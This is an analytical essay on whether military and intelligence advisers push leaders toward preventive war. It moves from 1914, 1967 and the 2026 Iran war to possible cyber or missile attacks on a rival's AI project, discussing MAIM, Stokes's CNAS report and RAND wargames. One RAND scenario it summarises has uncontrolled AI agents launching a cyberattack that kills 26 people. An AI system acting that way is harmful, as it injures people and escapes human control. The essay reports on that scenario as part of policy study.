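- **Junta:** a military ruler who answers to other officers.
- **Boss:** a civilian ruler whom nobody can restrain.
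- **Strongman:** a military ruler whom nobody can restrain.

Weeks found that machines, in which party officials can restrain a civilian dictator, were no more belligerent overall than democracies. She expected juntas, in which fellow officers can restrain a military dictator, to be more warlike than machines, because officers are readier than party officials to see force as useful. But she expected unrestrained dictators, whether civilian (bosses) or military (strongmen), to be the most dangerous, because nobody around them could stop a rash decision. Restraints on the ruler therefore mattered at least as much as whether he was a military officer.

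Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, doubts that military rule itself makes a country more aggressive. A country whose neighbours claim its land builds a large army, which can more easily seize power. The country will also have more military disputes, whoever governs it. Territorial threats may therefore explain why military rule and aggression go together. When Kim accounted for territorial rivalries, the link between military rule and starting disputes disappeared. Without that adjustment, he found the link only in disputes over territory, as his explanation predicts. In his results, civilian regimes under a single unrestrained ruler were the most belligerent, and monarchies were the most peaceful.

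Kim's result would suggest that the outlook of Israel's generals in 1967 came from the country's borders rather than from the generals themselves. But it cannot explain the disagreement within the Israeli government, because the ministers who wanted to wait faced the same borders.

### Leaders who have served

Horowitz and Stam studied individual leaders instead of regimes. They recorded the military background of more than 2,500 heads of state and government who held office between 1875 and 2004, and used data running to 2001 to check which of them started military disputes. They distinguished leaders who had fought from those who had served without seeing combat, reasoning that the second group would be comfortable with armed force but would never have learned how badly it can go.

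Their main model covers about 10,700 observations, roughly one for each leader in each year. After adjusting for the country's power, its type of government, the leader's age and whether the country had faced a recent military challenge, they estimated these chances of starting a dispute in a given year:

| Leader's background | Chance of starting a dispute |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
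| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel with military service but no combat | 24% |

Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were about 55 per cent more likely to start a dispute than leaders who had never served. These leaders, who included Kaiser Wilhelm II, were also more likely to start wars. In the raw figures, combat veterans started disputes in about 22 per cent of observations, against 14 per cent for leaders who had never served, but adjusting for power and political institutions removed most of that gap.

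In harsh autocracies and military regimes, however, leaders with combat experience were noticeably more aggressive. Horowitz and Stam suggest that these countries choose their leaders differently. A veteran who takes power in a coup has already shown that he will risk using force, whereas one who wins an election has usually persuaded voters that he is steady.

In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi compared the share of veterans among American political leaders with the country's military disputes from 1816 to 1992. When more of the leaders were veterans, the United States started fewer disputes but used more force in those it did start. In their surveys of American officers and civilian elites, people with military experience were also more reluctant to use force in many situations.

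These findings are hard to reconcile, because Feaver and Gelpi's veterans include many who never fought, the group that Horowitz and Stam found most dispute-prone. A president's own background may affect decisions differently from the mix of backgrounds among the people around him. Like Betts, however, Feaver and Gelpi found military men reluctant to start small military actions but inclined to use heavy force once one had started. The Joint Chiefs reasoned the same way when they rejected a limited strike on Cuba in 1962.

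### A general in power is not a general giving advice

These studies are weak evidence of how Rabin or Moltke would have behaved. The disputes in their data can be threats or minor clashes, far short of a surprise attack that opens a war. A general who runs a country also has problems that an adviser does not. When Argentina invaded the Falklands in April 1982, Leopoldo Galtieri had been in power for less than four months, and he had an unpopular regime to save as well as a military opportunity. He also had to weigh the diplomatic and economic consequences himself rather than leave them to a prime minister.

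A military adviser may feel free to press for war, as Israel's generals largely did in 1967, because civilian leaders will be responsible for the political consequences. Sechser's argument implies that an adviser may instead stress the risks, because the government will blame him if the operation fails. We cannot determine from data on military rulers which is more common.

Even a good record of military advice would need careful reading. For *Bargaining with the Military*, Payne (2023) interviewed dozens of former officials and senior officers about the Iraq War, including three coalition commanders. He identifies four ways in which Presidents Bush and Obama avoided an open quarrel with their generals: deferring to them, trading concessions with them, turning to other advisers instead, or arranging for the military to recommend what the president already wanted. They did this because disagreement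 was politically damaging. In wartime polls, an average of 76 per cent of Americans expressed high confidence in the military, compared with 40 per cent for the presidency.

If a president chooses his generals for their opinions, their formal advice partly reflects his own views. Payne's cases concern troop numbers in a war that had already begun, so they cannot show how often officers ask to start one. They do suggest that historians who look only for arguments will miss some military influence, because a leader who expects his generals to object to a policy may never propose it.

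### Two of only three

*Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by Dan Reiter, counts only three preemptive wars, and two of them are those of 1914 and 1967. Reiter thought that the political damage from attacking first usually deters governments, even when there is a military advantage. If he was right, anyone who uses 1914 and 1967 to study how states come to strike first is studying rare cases in which that deterrent failed.

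Generals urged an attack in both crises, but this does not show that their urging caused the wars. If officers pressed for an attack in half of all serious crises and civilian leaders always ignored them, about half of all preemptive wars would still begin with generals pressing for one. To measure the effect of the pressure, a researcher would also need to study crises that ended without war, both with and without officers asking for a strike.

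In Reiter's remaining case, China's entry into the Korean War, historians generally describe Mao Zedong, the political leader, as more eager to fight than several of his colleagues, including Lin Biao, one of his best generals. Reiter's list is also open to challenge because neither 1914 nor 1967 fits the definition of preemptive war neatly. Removing doubtful cases would make preemptive war look even rarer and leave almost no cases from which to draw conclusions about generals.

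### Israel's generals and Iran, 2010

Some senior Israeli officers have argued against striking first. In November 2012 the Israeli television programme *Uvda* reported a 2010 confrontation over Iran's nuclear facilities. According to Ynet's *Was Israel on verge of war in 2010?*, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, to put the defence establishment on "P Plus", an alert level for a possible strike, as they were about to leave a meeting of the seven most senior ministers.

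Ashkenazi and Dagan both objected strongly. Ashkenazi said that this was "not something you do if you're not sure you want to follow through". Dagan argued that only the security cabinet could decide to go to war, according to Naharnet's *TV: Netanyahu Ordered Iran Strike in 2010*, and the order never took effect. Israel National News stresses that neither man refused an order.

Defence minister Ehud Barak, who had backed the order, gave the programme a different explanation. In The Forward's *Israeli Army Resisted March to Iran War*, he recalls Ashkenazi telling him that the army was not capable of a successful strike. By Barak's account, they disagreed about readiness, whereas Ashkenazi's quoted words are about the danger of preparing for a war the government had not chosen. Both could have been true, but Barak had an obvious interest in blaming the army's limitations for his plan's failure.

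Global Issues' *Netanyahu's 2010 Order Was Not a Move to War on Iran* (2012) casts doubt on the more dramatic accounts of the episode, since details in the Israeli press suggest that nobody at the meeting thought Netanyahu had decided to attack. The episode is therefore good evidence that Israel's security chiefs resisted a high alert, but weaker evidence that they prevented a war. Resisting the alert was still significant, because military preparations in 1914 had alarmed the other side and made diplomacy harder, and Ashkenazi seems to have feared something similar.

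### What General Caine told Trump

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the weeks before, American news organizations reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had been warning about the risks. *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks* (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026) summarizes coverage by three of them up to 23 February. The *Washington Post* reported his concern that munitions shortages and a lack of allied support would put American personnel in more danger. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had also warned about running down air defences, and Axios that he had warned about a prolonged conflict.

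The *New York Times* later reported, according to Hvylya, that Caine presented several options at a meeting in the White House Situation Room on 18 February. He told Trump that a large campaign to topple Iran's government carried a high risk of American casualties, could destabilize the region and would use a lot of ammunition.

Trump called it "100 percent incorrect" that Caine opposed a war. He wrote that the general, like everybody else, would prefer to avoid one but thought it would be "something easily won". A Joint Staff spokesman declined to comment, according to Israel Hayom (2026). Boot's *Trump Should Take the U.S. Military’s Warning on Iran Seriously* notes that the newspapers had not reported the claim Trump was denying. In their accounts, Caine had neither supported nor opposed an attack, and was setting out the risks as the law requires.

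Caine's warnings about ammunition are the best-supported part of this record because several outlets reported them before the war and others repeated them afterwards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) states as fact that he told Trump before the war that the United States lacked the stockpiles for a long conflict. There is no good evidence that he advised against attacking. *When Staying in the Room Stops Being Enough* (O'Neill, 2026) criticizes him for softening his advice, apparently to keep his access to the president. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed sources, and only Trump has described Caine's opinion on the record.

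Caine's reported advice during the war was consistent with the earlier warnings. In late July he and Vice President JD Vance raised concerns about escalation at a White House meeting, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026). By August he was privately looking for a way out and doubted that air power alone could achieve Trump's aims, according to Ynet's *Trump’s top general seeks Iran war ‘off-ramp’ as US military options narrow* (2026). People close to a general have reason to publicize his doubts when a war is going badly, but that motive cannot explain the February warnings.

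Caine gave Trump different advice about two operations within two months. Axios' sources said that he had fully supported the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but was a "reluctant warrior" on Iran because he saw a greater risk of a long war and American casualties (from *Axios*, as quoted in *Joint Chiefs Chairman Warns Trump of Significant Risks if US Attacks Iran* (2026)).

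### When officers press and when they hold back

Caine's contrasting advice suggests that whether officers favor a strike depends heavily on how long they expect the war to last. An officer can promise to finish a raid, but a long campaign uses up his ammunition and exposes his troops, and he will have to explain any failure. This would also explain why Powell was wary of Bosnia, where he could see no end to the commitment. It does not explain why Moltke, who expected a European war to be ruinous, still urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize.

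Moltke, Israel's generals in 1967 and the American officers who watched the Soviet nuclear force grow all thought they would have to fight anyway and that their chances were getting worse. This belief seems to be the strongest influence, because it can make even a terrible war look better than waiting. Neither Ashkenazi nor Caine is reported to have argued that his country would lose a later war with Iran if it waited. In 2010 and 2026, the political leaders were more willing to act than the generals.

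Distance probably contributed to the officers' willingness to wait. Unlike Egypt in 1967, Iran had no army within reach of Israel or the United States, so officers could wait without fearing the sudden loss of their own forces. The advantage of attacking first over being attacked first was therefore much smaller than in 1967.

If Sechser is right, civilian supervision should matter too, and the secretive German general staff of 1914 fits his argument well. But Israel's generals in 1967 answered to an assertive cabinet and still pressed for war as hard as any officers in 1914. Strong civilian control may do more to stop a government from acting on advice to go to war than to stop officers from giving it.

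Officers may also look harder for flaws in a proposed attack when the idea isn't their own. In 1967 the generals proposed attacking and the ministers had to think of the objections, whereas in 2010 and 2026 officers raised objections to attacks that politicians were considering.

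## Who would plan a strike on a rival's AI project?

American military and intelligence agencies would draw up any plan to attack a Chinese AI project, and they would also supply most of the evidence on whether an attack was needed. A missile strike would presumably require an order from the president. Control over cyberattacks is looser, because a 2018 directive let the Pentagon start some offensive cyber operations without asking the White House first, and hackers have to begin preparing long before a crisis. Outsiders know far less about who would make these decisions in China.

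### Why a state might attack

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would sabotage one another's attempts to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney restates their reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. In this account, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds such a system alone, so they will use force to stop it. Analysts dispute whether governments would actually do so.

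The measures range from covert cyberattacks on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems, to missile strikes on those buildings and their power supplies. All of them would be preventive, since the attacker would act out of fear that its rival would become far stronger.

The rule for striking first needs a change here, because sabotage can fail. Let p be the chance that the rival's project, if left alone, does the state a loss of size L. Let C be the cost of attacking, including any retaliation, and q the chance that the attack removes the danger. Waiting costs pL on average. Attacking costs C, plus (1 − q)pL for the danger that remains if the attack fails. Attacking is therefore better when

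p > C / (qL)

If L is 100, again in arbitrary units, a cyberattack that costs 10 and is certain to work makes sense once p exceeds 10 per cent. If the same attack has only a one in four chance of working, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. Bombing that costs 70 and works nine times in ten has a threshold of 78 per cent. Low-cost, deniable sabotage is therefore more tempting than bombing, but only to a leader who believes the people telling him it will work.

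Hendrycks and his co-authors thought sabotage was relatively easy. Ferren's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* gives reasons to doubt that in China's case. Every cyberattack needs a way into the target's network, and China filters traffic at its borders, imposes security rules on network operators and increasingly uses its own technology. American hackers would have to study each target and build tools for it, since no "cyber missile" works against every system. Ferren helped write President Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy and was criticizing its successor, which put offence first, so he had a position to defend. He was also writing about stopping Chinese hackers, who can switch equipment more easily than an AI company can replace a large data centre. But breaking into the network would be hard in either case, and AI developers save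 copies of their models during training, so a damaged project might restart within weeks.

### Stokes's exercise

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, has asked how the United States might prepare for such an attack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his report *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. In it, he considers what Washington and Beijing would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, were imminent or already existed. He does not forecast when AGI will arrive.

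One of its nine recommendations is that the government rehearse deciding whether, when and how to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to track the resources that go into AGI, to open diplomatic channels with China, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. At an online event a week later, Stokes reportedly urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China had AGI. The agencies would also have to decide which buildings to hit and with which weapons.

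Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, in a passage quoted by the French site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, he also wrote that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He was less worried about cyberattacks, which he wrote "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That is a guess about how Beijing would react, and nobody has tested it on a project that a great power considered vital.

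The proposal drew angry responses. Wilkins described it as bombing the competition's data centres "to smithereens". William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking data centres because of how China might one day use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a shooting war between nuclear powers. The military section of China.com, a Chinese news site, ran a headline with nearly the same phrase.

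Hartung's objection is strong against a strike but weaker against an exercise. Bethmann seems to have learned very late of his army's plan for Liège, and an exercise that includes civilian leaders is one way for them to learn of such plans in time. It might also convince them that no strike would work. The request to the agencies is more worrying. If the Defense Department and the NSA decide what evidence would justify an attack, they will be setting the standard for evidence they collect themselves.

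Stokes's analysis also weakens the case for attacking. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence. That lowers L in the rule above. He doubts that AGI guides China's AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley's, which lowers p. He also warns that AGI may not appear at one clear moment that outsiders can observe, so an American president might never know whether he was acting too early, in time or too late.

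### Data centres in the war with Iran

Armed forces have already attacked data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Amazon confirmed that the strikes damaged the buildings and the power supply, and that water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. The sites were in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

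Two other reports are less certain. Georgia Tech notes that Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. It also cites a press report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre of the state-owned Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March.

These attacks show that data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, as Brookings also concludes. They give little evidence about whether a government would start a war to stop an AI project, because the targets were ordinary cloud and banking sites and the countries involved were already fighting.

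### The agencies in Washington and Beijing

Several organizations would have to contribute to a plan. The Chinese counterparts in this table are only rough matches, because China divides the work differently.

| Task | United States | Nearest counterpart in China |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting communications | NSA | Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), Ministry of State Security |
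| Attacking networks | Cyber Command | PLA Cyberspace Force |
| Running spies | CIA | Ministry of State Security |
| Striking with missiles or aircraft | Pentagon and its regional commands | PLA Rocket Force and air force |
| Giving the order | President | Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission |

One officer runs both the NSA, the main source of intercepted evidence about a Chinese AI project, and Cyber Command, the force that would attack the project's computers. In April 2025 the Trump administration fired General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts, and his top deputy at the NSA. An acting chief then ran both organizations for almost a year, until the Senate confirmed Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*.

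Rudd had spent much of his career in special operations and had been deputy commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, he wrote that his first priority would be to immerse himself in the technical expertise of his new staff. This was a sensible answer, but it means the general who briefs the president on an attack would depend on specialists several ranks below him.

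An American president would have more sources of advice than the Kaiser had. The CIA has its own analysts, and the Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign armed forces. The director of national intelligence is the president's principal adviser on intelligence, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs his principal military adviser. In June 2026 President Trump made foreign AI a priority for all the intelligence agencies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered the director of national intelligence to concentrate on collecting and analysing foreign AI technology that threatens the United States. These agencies may disagree usefully, as the CIA and Israeli intelligence did in 1967, but they may also all rely on the same few intercepts.

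Congress created a civilian post, assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, to supervise Cyber Command. Katherine Sutton was the command's chief technology adviser when she was nominated for the post in 2025. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton*, she promised to warn her superiors where military operations might conflict with policy and to recruit more civilian experts. She also wanted the Pentagon to be ready to speed up its cyber operations. Someone from inside the command can question its technical claims much better than a politician can, but she may also share its assumptions.

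Xi leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces. Ferren describes a large network of private contractors, universities and technology firms that supports the military and intelligence hackers. PLA officers have also written publicly about AGI in war. One example is *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, co-written by Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, according to the translator. An article by senior academics shows that the PLA is thinking about AGI, but not that it has a plan to attack an American laboratory.

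### Who can approve a cyberattack

By law, the president gives orders to the American armed forces through the secretary of defense, who passes them to the commanders, including the head of Cyber Command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs gives advice and passes messages but commands nobody. A separate rule requires the president to approve each CIA covert action in writing.

Trump changed the first of these chains in August 2018, when he signed a directive called NSPM-13. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* describes it as giving the Pentagon and Cyber Command unique authority to begin cyber operations without White House approval. The Biden administration later reviewed the directive and considered withdrawing some of that authority. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, objected that operations against adversaries such as Russia needed "speed and agility", according to WisPolitics'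 *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*. Ferren writes that over time, successive administrations have given Cyber Command wider authority and a simpler approval process.

The current extent of the delegation is not public. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) explains that presidents need not publish such directives and may classify them. Wrecking a project that Beijing considered vital could start a war, so a defense secretary would be very unlikely to order it alone. Breaking into the project's network and staying there unnoticed is a much smaller step and could plausibly go ahead on delegated authority. The NSA might enter the same network only to gather intelligence, which is its ordinary work.

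Several things changed in 2026, mostly in favour of speed and offence:

- In March the White House published a cyber strategy that led with offensive operations. Johnson, in *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries*, quotes its aim of defeating adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". The text ran to four pages, whereas the strategy of 2018 had 40, according to Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026).
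- In June NSPM-11 replaced Biden's rules on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it as putting quick adoption ahead of careful governance. The memorandum promises to protect the chain of command, but some of its guidance is in a classified annex.
- In August Trump signed a memorandum that will let approved private companies carry out cyberattacks for the government.

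The August memorandum would not allow a contractor to sabotage a Chinese state AI project. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes it as a measure against foreign criminal organizations. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), explains that officials from the justice and homeland security departments must approve every operation in writing. A company must also tell the government if it comes to believe that an operation could kill people or amount to an armed attack. The memorandum does mean, however, that more people outside the armed forces will learn how to conduct cyberattacks.

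None of the published texts openly moves the decision to attack another great power below the president. A secret one might.

### Mobilization could be seen

A general who wanted to mobilize in 1914 needed his ruler's signature, and the other side soon found out about the mobilization. Cyber sabotage can be carried out without a leader's signature and can go unnoticed for longer.

| | Mobilization, 1914 | Cyber sabotage | Missile strike |
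|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves it** | The ruler, with ministers' signatures in Russia and Germany | Perhaps the Pentagon for the preparations, probably the president for a major attack | The president |
| **When the rival notices** | Within about a day | Perhaps only after the damage, or never | On impact, or earlier if it sees forces moving |
| **Who can check the military claims** | Other staff officers | Specialists at the NSA and Cyber Command | Military planners, and any agency with satellite images |

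In Russia, collecting the signatures for the first mobilization order took long enough that the Kaiser's telegram arrived and the Tsar canceled the order. Mobilization frightened the other side, but it also showed every foreign ministry in Europe how serious the crisis had become.

Hackers may spend months or years getting into a network before anyone proposes an attack. A president could take office and find that his agencies already had access to a Chinese AI company's computers. He would then be deciding whether to use that access, with much of the work already done and no public steps left to take.

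If China found the intruders, it could not easily tell whether they had come to spy or to destroy, because both need the same access. American officials have faced the same problem with Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that got into American infrastructure. Ferren treats such intrusions as preparation for war.

Secrecy is also a problem for MAIM, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. In 1914 everyone knew that Russia could mobilize. But an agency that reveals how it could sabotage a data centre shows the owner what to repair, so governments can only boast about their hackers in general terms, as Trump's administrations have. A threatened missile strike is easier to believe, but also much more likely to lead to war.

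### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report written with the help of an AI chatbot. The report, which circulated in the US military, said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

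Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and it got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer in the usual layout of an intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other report, and it circulated through the military. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed troops were preparing to board the ship.

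Officials stopped the operation after checking the underlying intelligence and finding the chatbot's mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits an analyst at the command with discovering that AI had produced the report. In Schuler's version, which is easier to follow, an analyst there made the error and other people found it. CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying.

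The story depends on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One of the four said the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since China could have answered a boarding with a protest. Each source was also in a position to know only part of the episode, with two describing the boarding party and two the aircraft. But their accounts fit together, and none makes the military look good.

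The aircraft took off before anyone had checked the original evidence. Each person who passed the report on could see its conclusion, but would have had to ask for the intercepts to see how weak it was. This could have happened with a careless human analyst. Armies acted on false reports long before chatbots, and in May 1967 a false Soviet warning about Israeli troops helped start a crisis. But AI made it easier for one person to produce something that looked like an agency's finished work. Schuler adds that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems, with no common standard for checking what they produce.

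Schuler does not say who approved the flights or whether any civilian leader knew about them. For a strike on an AI project, those questions matter more than the chatbot's error. In 1967 Weizman's warning about bombers over Dimona went to Eshkol, who kept it from his ministers and waited. If officers in 2026 sent aircraft towards a Chinese ship on their own authority, no politician had the chance to wait as Eshkol did.

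The military was meanwhile expanding its use of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, covering everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and wanted to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff. In August Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, warned that AI was damaging leaders' confidence in digital information. He blamed hostile actors with simple AI tools, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), but the false information a few months earlier had come from his own command.

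China's military could make the same mistake. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a language model on intercepts, satellite images and reports from spies, to help at every stage of intelligence work. Recorded Future thinks the PLA has probably bought generative AI for some intelligence tasks, though the patent application does not prove that anyone uses the proposed system.

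The error about the ship was fairly easy to catch. The report was about physical cargo, so officials could compare it with the manifest and the intercepts, and a boarding party would eventually have opened the containers. A report that a Chinese laboratory was a month from AGI would be much harder to check. Analysts might have some intercepted messages, an estimate of how many chips the laboratory was using and perhaps a few test results. Experts who agreed on all of these could still disagree about what they meant. Bombing the data centre would not settle the question, because it would destroy much of the evidence.

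## Would security agencies push leaders to strike a rival's AI project?

Security agencies would probably press early for permission to break into a rival's AI project and prepare to sabotage it. There is less reason to expect them to press for missile strikes on a nuclear-armed country. No government has openly faced this choice, so the closest evidence comes from exercises in which officials and analysts have played a president's senior advisers. The participants' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

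### RAND's exercises

RAND runs two-hour sessions in which ten to sixteen people respond to an AI crisis set about a year in the future. Participants often play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, including Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise.

RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario six times. It opens with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, and then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's normal procedures. Players who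 worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

An aggressive response need not mean an attack. Predd and colleagues describe players who wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Sabotage could do that, but so could export controls or subsidies. The players also struggled to judge whether China's timetable and the company's claim were believable.

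The Robot Insurgency game gives a better idea of how readily players turn to force. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began with a cyberattack of unknown origin, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players said that if China was responsible, this was an act of war, and the United States should act to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could not do both, and not knowing whether more attacks were coming made them favour harsher responses. In the second half they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were to blame, so a government that had already moved against China would have been confronting the country whose help it needed.

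Neither account separates military from civilian advice, though several military officials took part. Predd and colleagues sort their findings by what players believed. Smith and colleagues list 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Players also represented their assigned offices only loosely, so the person playing the defense secretary could argue for their own views.

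Role-play can show what advisers would want to know and which plans they would lack. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Role-play is poor evidence of how hard real agencies would push, because players risk no budget or promotion and no subordinates have spent weeks lobbying them. The players also had to accept a script in which China was racing for AGI. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticizes news media for treating disaster scenarios as evidence of the threat they depict. He was writing about AI companies' own rehearsals, but people could easily make the same mistake with RAND's.

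### Why agencies might press for an attack

A president would learn about a secret Chinese project mainly from his intelligence agencies, and would find their estimate hard to check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. In 1967, by contrast, the CIA could count Egyptian divisions in Sinai and dispute Israel's figures. An agency could alarm a president without exaggerating, by preparing for the worst plausible case, as officers usually do.

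Agencies might also believe that they were running out of time. The fear would be of an "intelligence recursion", the term Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* for AI systems doing AI research without human help and designing their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, but David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it might take only days or weeks. A week of diplomacy would use up about 2 per cent of the time available to stop the recursion if it lasted a year, but a third if it lasted three weeks. A president told only that "every day counts" would not know which estimate his advisers had in mind.

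Hackers also face time pressure, because they can lose their access whenever the target replaces equipment or discovers them. The people who spent two years getting in would be the first to notice that they might soon be shut out, and they would also tell the president how well the sabotage would work.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, cyber forces need little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centres, since preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is already part of their job. They give this as a reason to think governments will take the danger seriously. It also means that cyber forces would probably have plans ready in a crisis. Having a plan does not in itself put pressure on leaders, since general staffs keep many plans that they never recommend using. But it gives officers something definite to propose when diplomats can offer only more talks.

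### Why they might hold back

An agency that sabotaged a rival's AI project would lose its best source of intelligence on it. If American hackers wrecked a Chinese training run, the owners would realize that someone had broken in and would look for other intruders. The NSA might prefer to keep listening, especially if it expected to give the president enough warning to act later. But the same officer heads the NSA and Cyber Command, so he might choose between spying and sabotage himself, and the president might never hear the case for the other option.

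A country that is behind can also try to keep up by spying. Delaney suggests that China might not need to attack if it could keep stealing American models as they improved, although it might have too few chips to compete even with the same models. This is a weaker reason for American agencies to hold back while American AI is ahead.

Officers would also have to consider how a nuclear power would respond. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. He adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military strength that an attack on it might look like a much wider one. General Caine reportedly warned President Trump about a long war with Iran, and a war with China would be far more dangerous. But the officers who planned covert sabotage might not have to fight the war that followed. The American army and air force disagreed over preventive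 war in the 1950s partly for this reason, and cyber commanders and admirals might disagree over sabotage in the same way.

Many of the players in Robot Insurgency said that AI talent was concentrated in private companies, so the government might need those companies' help to analyse an unfamiliar system. Company engineers could tell a president that an agency's warning was implausible. But they would not be neutral, because a company that wants public money or lighter regulation gains from an alarming account of China's progress. In 1914 and 1967 the main pressure for speed came from officers and ministers, but in an AI crisis company executives might add to it.

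Security agencies clearly have an incentive to break into a rival's network, which is cheap, useful for spying and close to their normal work. Their incentives for sabotage are mixed. A missile strike would probably appeal only to officers who thought a Chinese success would be disastrous and war was coming anyway.

### Would an attack make sense?

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work, taking China as the possible attacker. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay the American work by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work.

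His first two figures alone imply a 42 per cent chance of an attack that causes a long delay. Including failed attempts would raise the total. But he counts hacking and covert sabotage as well as bombing, so this is not a forecast of missile strikes. He also treats each country as a single decision-maker, an assumption he thinks fits China better than the United States. His estimate therefore cannot show whether security agencies would make an attack more likely.

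Hendrycks, who helped write the original MAIM proposal, and Khoja defend it against critics. They argue that a race to superintelligence would cause conflict with or without MAIM, and that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had warned that poor intelligence might lead governments to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that danger but attribute it to the race itself.

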